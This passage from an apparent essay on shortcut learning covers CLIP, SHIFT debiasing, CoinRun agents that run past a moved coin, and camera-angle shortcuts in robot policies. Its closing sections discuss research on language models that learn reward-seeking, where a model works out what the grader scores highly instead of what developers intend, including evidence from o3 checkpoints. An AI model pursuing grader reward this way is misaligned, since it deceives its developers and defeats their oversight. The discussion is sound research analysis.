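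Other evidence is more favourable to CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at separating real members of a category from images that only contained a misleading cue, and that larger versions did better still. CLIP had more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing inside the image. These failures come from training on captions, which linear classifiers trained on labelled photographs don't use.

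### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If a text classifier relies on a spurious feature, researchers can try to remove that feature from its activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a small Pythia language model to tell professors from nurses, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels just as well as profession did.

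SHIFT starts from sparse autoencoders, which divide the model's activations into features. It estimates how much each feature matters by

change in loss ≈ −f × g,

where f is the feature's strength and g is the average gradient of the loss as the feature goes from f to zero. If f is 2 and g is −0.3, removing the feature would raise the loss by about 0.6. This left 67 important features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each one, judged that 55 had nothing to do with the profession, and set those to zero. They then retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

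| Classifier | Answer matches profession (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. After the gender-related features were removed and the classifier was retrained, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The person who judged the features supplied the missing information. As with converting Colored MNIST to greyscale, retraining worked because little of the gender cue was left to learn.

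*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this test was too easy. Ten of the 55 features came from the very start of the model, where each activation represents a single word. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, while removing the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent on the worst group. The post also describes a much simpler remedy that needs no sparse autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A classifier trained this way on an early layer reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, but one trained on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used reached only 86.5 per cent accuracy.

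Deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT doesn't, because a person inspecting the list of features could notice an unexpected one. But they had chosen the data for its link between gender and profession, so they knew what to look for. Their experiment shows that SHIFT can remove a known cue without balanced data, but not that it can find an unknown one.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried to automate the search for shortcuts. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers use statistical tests to keep only the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove each remaining pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure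 whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

On MNLI, UNMASK again found word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa used six, so a cue in the data does not affect every model trained on it. The edits also provide the comparison that HANS lacked, because they change the overlap while keeping the rest of the item similar. Retraining with the patterns balanced across labels raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. However, these cues had been well known for years, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text that described them. A stronger test would plant an unpublished cue and check whether the method finds it.

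### Web-scale data and unfamiliar tests

Training on much of the web probably weakens some cues by adding examples that contradict them. In the slant calculation, the share of conflicting examples determined whether the model abandoned slant, and the total number made no difference. SNLI's workers seldom used "nobody" in an entailed sentence, but ordinary writing is full of true statements with negative words, so training on it should weaken the association between negation and contradiction. But most polar bears in web photographs are on snow, and collecting more photographs from the web won't change that proportion. This may be why CLIP handles polar bears on grass worse than those on snow.

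Web-scale training also makes it hard to say which tests are out of distribution, because most developers don't publish their training data. Even public data are difficult to check. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact thirteen-word sequences from ANLI and MNLI. They found matches for the premises of about 72 per cent of the items in ANLI's first round, mostly because ANLI uses passages from Wikipedia, and 21 per cent of MNLI's. They found few matches for the hypotheses. Models kept more of their accuracy on MNLI, which had less overlap, so memorised premises can't explain the difference. But the search would miss paraphrased copies.

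The models can't have seen Wikipedia sentences from after September 2026, so good results on them rule out memorisation. These results don't rule out a shortcut that works throughout Wikipedia, because the models have seen millions of older sentences in the same style. Comparing MNLI-style items with cue-free ones is more useful because the researchers controlled how the two sets differ.

Conflict tests have the same advantage when they are new. Once researchers publish one, later models may train on it, and a good score could then mean that they learned the test's own patterns. HANS is especially vulnerable to this because its sentences follow a few templates. Madaan and colleagues found almost no text from HANS in the training data of two models they had built, but outsiders can't repeat that check on a model whose training data are secret.

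## Experiments that change how varied the training data are

MNIST and the house-number photographs differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of variety. Games and robot simulators allow better experiments because researchers can choose how much each factor varies and then retrain the same kind of network. In most of these experiments, more variety weakened shortcuts, but only when the right factor varied more. In one case, more variety made a shortcut worse.

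### More levels in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits, saws and enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level at random. Networks learn the game by reinforcement learning, which has no labelled answers. A network tries actions and sometimes receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin.

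In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on about two billion steps of the game. The network took one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time as input and produced a probability for each action and an estimate of how likely it was to finish the level. After training, it failed about one level in 200.

To find out which objects raised or lowered that estimate, the researchers wrote the activations of the third layer as sums of a few patterns, much as dictionary learning does. They then computed how much each pattern contributed to the estimate at each place in the picture. Several patterns matched objects, such as coins, saws and enemies. To check that the network used these patterns, the researchers edited its weights to remove the effect of the saw pattern. The network then lost 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed.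 When they made the saws invisible instead, the unedited network lost 32.20 per cent of levels this way. The pattern therefore carried some, but not all, of the network's information about saws.

Next they trained networks on fixed sets of levels, varying the number of levels in the set. Two of the researchers judged eight features of each network on whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table gives averages over two networks for each number of levels, and the last column is also averaged over both judges.

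| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.8 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.3 | 84 |

A network trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but fewer than two thirds of new ones. Its estimate of success rose smoothly during each level, probably because it had memorised how long each level took. Its features also responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Training on more levels made memorising harder and increased the benefit of detecting the obstacles.

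From this the researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the same level of abstraction. A feature that people can recognise, such as "saw", has to work in many situations, and a network doesn't need to learn one when memorising a few scenes is enough. The researchers were less sure that varied data would lead to interpretable features, because a network also doesn't need to learn features that don't help with its task.

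The scores are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. But the trend is too large for these problems to explain easily, since all four scores lay between 10 and 22 per cent at 1,000 levels and between 75 and 90 per cent at 30,000. Because the number of levels changed both generalisation and interpretability, the experiment can't show that either one produces the other, and the researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven.

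One of their own results suggests that it needs refining. CoinRun randomises the layout of each level but draws it with a small stock of pictures, and the network's early layers seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours. The researchers therefore added low-level visual variety, using noise and randomly generated pictures for the objects. They then generated images that strongly activate a chosen unit, a method that gives recognisable patterns for networks trained on photographs. For most layers of the CoinRun network, the images were still featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that a few small configurations of pixels were still enough to play the game. If so, the added variety had not made the old shortcuts any less useful.

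### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the program always put the coin at the right-hand end, however many levels it generated. An agent that learned to seek the coin and an agent that learned to run to the end of the level therefore earned the same reward, and more levels could not distinguish between them. Likewise, the clerk's digits stay in the middle of the box however many the clerk writes.

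Another group tested which rule the agents had learned by putting the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided saws and enemies skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only when it was in their way. The network from the 2020 study did the same, although it had trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this behaviour as a well-known example of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reason.

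The result also suggests that inspecting features can mislead. The 2020 network had a feature that responded to coins and raised its estimate of success, but this doesn't establish that the network was pursuing coins. When the second group applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. In one game they followed step by step, the estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. A feature that is easy to recognise in the training data can still be part of a shortcut, because the coin and the end of the level always appear together in those data. This evidence is indirect, though, because these networks don't use the estimate to choose their actions.

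The second group also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. The higher the proportion of these levels, the fewer agents ran past the coin in the test. Moving it in only 2 per cent of levels cut these failures to about a third, whereas an endless supply of levels with a fixed coin had left the shortcut intact. This agrees with the slant calculation, in which only the share of conflicting examples mattered.

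However, agents trained with moved coins died or got stuck more often. Reaching a coin on a high ledge takes more skill than running right, and an agent that has started to look for coins may not yet be good at reaching them. An agent that dies early also can't run past the coin, so the drop in agents running past it may slightly overstate how many had learned to pursue it.

The same group built other games in which more than one goal was consistent with the training. In one, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and in the test it went to that corner regardless of where the cheese was. In another, an agent learned to reach a yellow gem, and when it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always chose the star. This matches the preference for colour over shape that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

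A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The keys and chests looked the same as before, but their ratio had never varied in training. Checking the pictures for odd backgrounds or colours would have missed this.

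In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a larger scale, training agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents' behaviour in those environments depended on salient features. This is consistent with the idea that agents rely on the more available feature when the training data don't determine which one to use.

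### Measuring variety in robot data

Robot training data raise a different problem because they usually come from many laboratories. A robot policy is a network that takes camera images, and often a written instruction, and outputs movements. Most policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, called episodes. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes, but each laboratory recorded its own tasks in its own rooms with its own cameras.

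In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its subsets. In a simulator, all three kept trying to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another subset. The researchers suspected that the policies recognised a subset by its appearance and performed one of its tasks regardless of the instruction.

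To measure how varied each subset was, Xing and colleagues passed the first image of every episode through two pretrained vision networks and scaled the combined output to a vector of length 1. For two random images from the same subset, with vectors h and h′, they defined

diversity = 1 / average of e^(−t‖h − h′‖²).

The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. At t = 20, two vectors 10 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.54, and two that are 30 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.005. A subset of k equally common scenes, each very different from the others and always looking exactly the same, would have a diversity of almost exactly k. Diversity can therefore be read as a rough count of distinguishable scenes. Disparity uses the same formula for pairs of images from different subsets, so it is high when images in different subsets are rarely similar.

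At this setting, the robot subsets were far less diverse than the photograph collections that Xing and colleagues compared them with. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset intended to be varied, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Most subsets contained fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one subset. The comparison of disparity depended on t. With a loose standard of similarity, the robot subsets looked more alike than the photograph collections did, since most showed objects on a table indoors. With a strict standard, they looked more separate, because images from different laboratories were rarely nearly identical.

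Vision networks trained on ordinary photographs may represent different tabletops similarly, which would lower the measured diversity of robot data. But this can't explain the lack of shared tasks, because Xing and colleagues counted those from the written instructions.

### What the camera angle tells about the object

Suppose two subsets of equal size share no objects or camera angles, and object and angle are independent within each subset. Object and angle are still dependent in the combined data, because the angle identifies the subset and the subset limits which objects are possible.

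Xing and colleagues measure this with entropy and mutual information. The entropy H of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. With n equally likely values it is log₂ n, so two values give 1 bit and eight values give 3. The mutual information I between two factors is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They normalise it as

normalised I = 2I / (H(object) + H(angle)).

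Let C be the sum of four entropies, those of object and angle in each of the two subsets. If the subsets share no objects and no angles, the entropy of the object in the combined data is its average entropy within the subsets, plus 1 bit for which subset it belongs to. The same is true of the angle, so the two entropies add up to C/2 + 2. An angle reveals the subset and nothing else about the object, so I is exactly 1 bit. The result is

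normalised I = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

The table shows this for C = 0, 4 and 12, and for a fourth case where only the angles vary. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing the object from the angle alone.

| In each subset | C (bits) | Normalised I | I (bits) | Object guessed from angle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 object, 1 angle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 objects, 2 angles | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
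| 8 objects, 8 angles | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 1 object, 8 angles | 6 | 0.4 | 1 | 100 |

Xing and colleagues use the normalised figure to measure the spurious correlation and conclude that variety within subsets weakens it. But the mutual information stays at one bit however large C becomes, so the angle always identifies which subset the robot is in. With eight objects per subset, a policy can no longer do the task from the angle alone and must also use the instruction. It could still learn to choose only among the eight objects paired with the current angle.

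The last row shows that the normalised figure can also fall without the shortcut getting any weaker. Seeing one object from eight angles instead of one lowers the figure from 1 to 0.4, but the angle still predicts the object perfectly. Varying the angle may still help, because learning which eight angles go with each object is harder for a policy than learning one. In the terms used earlier, varying the objects lowers the angle's predictivity, while varying the angle can lower only its availability as long as the subsets stay separate.

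To remove the information itself, the subsets have to overlap. Let O be the sum, over every object and angle that occurs in both subsets, of its probability in the first subset plus its probability in the second. O is 0 if nothing is shared and 4 if everything is. Xing and colleagues derive the limit

normalised I ≤ (4 − O) / (C + 4 − O),

which falls to zero when everything is shared. However, their proof treats a shared object or angle as if it carried no information about the subset. That is true only if it is equally common in both, a condition they don't state.

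Laboratories that want to remove a cue by sharing objects or camera angles between subsets must also use them in similar proportions. Suppose two subsets both contain a cup and a ball, filmed from the left and from the right. In the first, 90 per cent of episodes use the cup and, independently, 90 per cent use the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10 per cent. The subsets share both objects and both angles, so O is 4 and the limit is zero. But in the combined data, the cup appears with the left camera in (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41 per cent of episodes, and the ball appears with the right camera in another 41 per cent. Guessing the object from the camera is therefore right 82 per cent of the time, and the mutual information between object and camera is about 0.32 bits.

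### Camera angles in a simulator

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated arm that moves a bowl onto a red plate. The ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. Each training set combined two subsets, each with its own starting positions and range of camera angles. The researchers then ran a conflict test, which paired positions from one subset with camera angles from the other. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly performed the task that went with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

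The researchers varied the width of the two ranges of angles, the distance between their centres, the number of starting positions in each subset (from one to five), and whether the positions of the two subsets were intermingled or apart. They used three policies. Diffusion Policy takes only images as input, while MiniVLA and π₀ also take the instruction. π₀ had already been trained on large robot datasets.

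All three policies, including the pretrained one, relied less on the shortcut when the ranges of angles were wider and closer together. With narrow ranges that were far apart, every policy relied completely on the angle and never succeeded in the conflict test. As the data became more varied, the shortcut score fell first and successes appeared later, so the policies stopped following the angle before they could do the task. More starting positions helped the two policies that take instructions but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to use instead when the angle became less useful.

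Every task had 200 demonstrations in every condition, so the experiments on angles changed variety without changing the amount of data. They therefore isolate the effect of variety better than the CoinRun experiments, where adding levels increased both the variety and the number of distinct examples. The experiment on starting positions isolates it less well than the experiments on angles, because each additional position added 200 demonstrations.

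Widening the ranges around fixed centres also brings the ranges closer together, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety within subsets from the effect of distance between them. Xing and colleagues also chose the angles to cover the region in which each policy switched from the shortcut to the instruction. Their results are therefore good evidence that variety in angles can cause the switch, but not good evidence of how much variety a real collection needs.

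The effect of distance matches the earlier prediction that a smaller range of slants should weaken a shortcut. Xing and colleagues give a similar explanation with a linear model. At the start of training, the gradient for a factor is proportional to the distance between its values in the two subsets, so the model initially learns camera angle faster when the angles differ a lot, as in gradient starvation. They suggest that policies follow the scene and not the instruction because instructions differ much less between subsets than images do. However, the image and text distances were measured with different networks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

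### A third object on a real arm

Xing and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and two cameras. In the training data, the instruction was always to put a bag of tissues on a plate when the left camera was used, and a bag of snacks when the right camera was used. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the camera distinguished the tasks. After further training on these data, π₀ often picked the wrong bag when the cameras were swapped.

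The researchers tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third task, with another object, filmed by both cameras. The second used an image-generating model to create a version of every image as the other camera would have seen it.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
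| With generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two-bag set-up had 20 demonstrations per subset and ten trials per condition. If each success rate here combines ten trials in each direction, the rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. With the third object, the improvement over the first row is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two remedies could easily be due to chance.

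Adding the third object helped more than the theory guarantees. If the third object makes up half of each subset, the camera still carries half a bit of information about the object, and it still predicts the task perfectly for the two original bags. A policy could therefore have learned to do the third task when the instruction mentions it and otherwise to follow the camera. But a policy has to read the instruction to tell the third task from the others, and once it does that, it gains little from the camera. This may have been easy for π₀ because it had learned to follow instructions in its earlier training, so a policy trained from scratch might need more help.

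The experiment also lacks a control that added the same number of demonstrations of the original two tasks. The theory predicts that the extra demonstrations would not have helped, since the task would have been just as predictable from the camera. Without this control, though, some of the gain could come from longer or richer training.

Generated images address the cue more directly because they show each task from both cameras. A small shortcut still remained, perhaps because generated images look slightly different from real ones, and a policy could use that difference to identify the camera originally paired with the task. In a related experiment, a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth in front of one camera and a watermelon on a bare table in front of the other. Digitally swapping the fruits lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

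### When more angles made things worse

In another simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own angle. MiniVLA's success in the conflict test fell to zero, although the test used the same positions and angles as before.

Identifying one of ten equally common tasks takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits. If two angles are each shared by five tasks, the angle supplies 1 of these bits, and the normalised mutual information is 0.46. If every task has its own angle, the angle supplies all 3.3 bits, and the normalised mutual information is 1. Yet the second dataset is more varied when measured by the number of angles, because it has ten instead of two.

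Real datasets contain the same mistake. In one subset of Open X-Embodiment, the background changed as people moved about the laboratory, and the task changed over the same period, so backgrounds and tasks became linked. In another, each scene had its own task. In a third, occasional lighting changes also split the data into visibly separate groups, but they were unrelated to the task, so the lighting could not become a shortcut.

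Xing and colleagues advise laboratories to hold constant the factors that are hard to vary and to vary the important ones independently of each other. If the camera angle is constant, a policy can't use it to predict which object to pick up. But holding a factor constant has the same drawback as MNIST's centring, because a policy may come to depend on exactly where things appear in the image. The advice is sound if the robot will keep the same camera, but riskier if someone may move it.

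### Strategies that work in every environment

More variety could also strengthen an unintended strategy, if that strategy works on all of the data. This concern comes from research on language models, which developers now train by reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, such as programming and mathematics. A grader scores the answers in each task, and it may be a program or another model. A reward-seeking model chooses its answer by working out what the grader will score highly, instead of trying to do what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that this strategy reliably earns a high reward under almost any reward function.

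Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains in words why variety favors reward-seeking: training reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more circumstances than a narrow one. To illustrate with numbers, suppose each update multiplies the weight of the strategies it reinforces by e^0.01, and training lasts 1,000 updates. A trick that works in only one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. With one environment, every update reinforces both, and the trick keeps its advantage. With ten environments, each has its own trick, which training reinforces only 100 times, while every update still reinforces reward-seeking. Each trick's weight grows by a factor of 2.7 and that of reward-seeking by a factor of 22,000, so reward-seeking ends up with about eight times the weight of each trick.

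This calculation assumes that training reinforces a rare strategy as often as a common one, but a model can't be rewarded for a strategy it hasn't tried. *Physics of RL* uses a fuller mathematical model and reaches a similar hypothesis, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, more diversity can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. If both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking emerges and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor each time.

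Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from four organisations, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's trait more common. Most discussion of how traits spread during training has been qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test its claims by measurement.

The existing experiments don't test whether more varied training favours reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, but the versions differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in how varied it was. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the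 same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time on few and on many environments and compare them.

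By the same argument, varied training should also favour skills such as arithmetic and careful reading, which help in many environments too. Whether reward-seeking gains more than these skills depends on how easily a model can learn each and how much reward each adds, which the number of environments doesn't determine.

### Which variety removes which cue

Adding variety to the training data removes a cue if it changes how well the cue predicts the right answer. New CoinRun levels made memorised routes useless, because each level needed a different route, but always running right still worked until researchers moved the coin. For MNIST, adding more digits from the same forms would be like adding levels, and shifting the digits would be like moving the coin. Training Mu and Gilmer's network on shifted digits fixed most of its errors on them.

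Varying the cue has a weaker effect if each new value still goes with one answer. Showing the same object from more camera angles can make a policy's shortcut harder to learn, but the angle remains informative unless all the objects are seen from the same angles in similar proportions. If each new angle appears with only one task, the added angles let the policy identify the task from the angle.

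None of these remedies works against reward-seeking, because the "right answer" in reinforcement learning is whatever the grader rewards. When the grader and the developers disagree on an example, training favours the model that follows the grader, so adding conflicting examples would strengthen reward-seeking. Using a different grader for each task would not help either, since a model can try to work out what each one rewards. And if every grader rewarded exactly what the developers intended, seeking reward and doing what the developers intended would earn the same reward throughout training, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.
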